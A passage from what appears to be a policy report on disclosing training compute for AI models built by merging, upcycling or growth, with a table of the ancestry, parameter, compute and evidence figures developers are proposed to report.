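No single figure serves all these purposes, so developers should report each component of the compute separately and let readers combine them. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that an auditor can check. For each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning, the developer would describe its purpose, any use of open resources, the calculation and the reasons for any estimates or exemptions. Erben, Negele and colleagues also propose that developers record the chips used, how efficiently they ran, the length of training and the model's parameter counts.

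They would let developers leave out details of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. For reused models, this allowance should apply separately to the model's own compute and its inherited compute. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the whole search behind an evolutionary merge, which accounts for nearly all of that model's own compute.

The table lists what developers should report for each method. The examples are the merge of six specialists with a 7-billion-parameter base, the upcycled 7-billion-parameter model, and the model grown from 17 to 70 billion parameters.

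| Figure | Merging | Upcycling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Every parent, any shared base, and who trained each | The dense parent, the checkpoint used, and any specialist models | Every earlier version and the checkpoint at which it was enlarged |
| Parameters | Total and active | Total and active, before and after conversion | Total and active at each size |
| Own compute | The arithmetic, all evaluations used in a search, and any later training | 6 × active parameters × new tokens | 6 × active parameters × new tokens at the final size, or less if some layers are frozen |
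| Inherited compute | The base's training once, plus each parent's extra training | The parent's training once, regardless of the number of copies | The sum of all earlier stages, each calculated at its own size |
| Example: own and cumulative FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁰ and 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²² and 1.13 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²¹ and 1.67 × 10²² |
| Discarded work, listed separately | Fine-tuned models left out of the merge | Trial runs with other starting points | Trial runs with other growth methods or times |
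| Evidence of what reuse saved | Scores of the merge, the base and the best parent on tests not used in the search | A training curve for the same mixture from random weights, or a statement that none exists | A from-scratch run with the same cumulative compute, or a statement that none exists |
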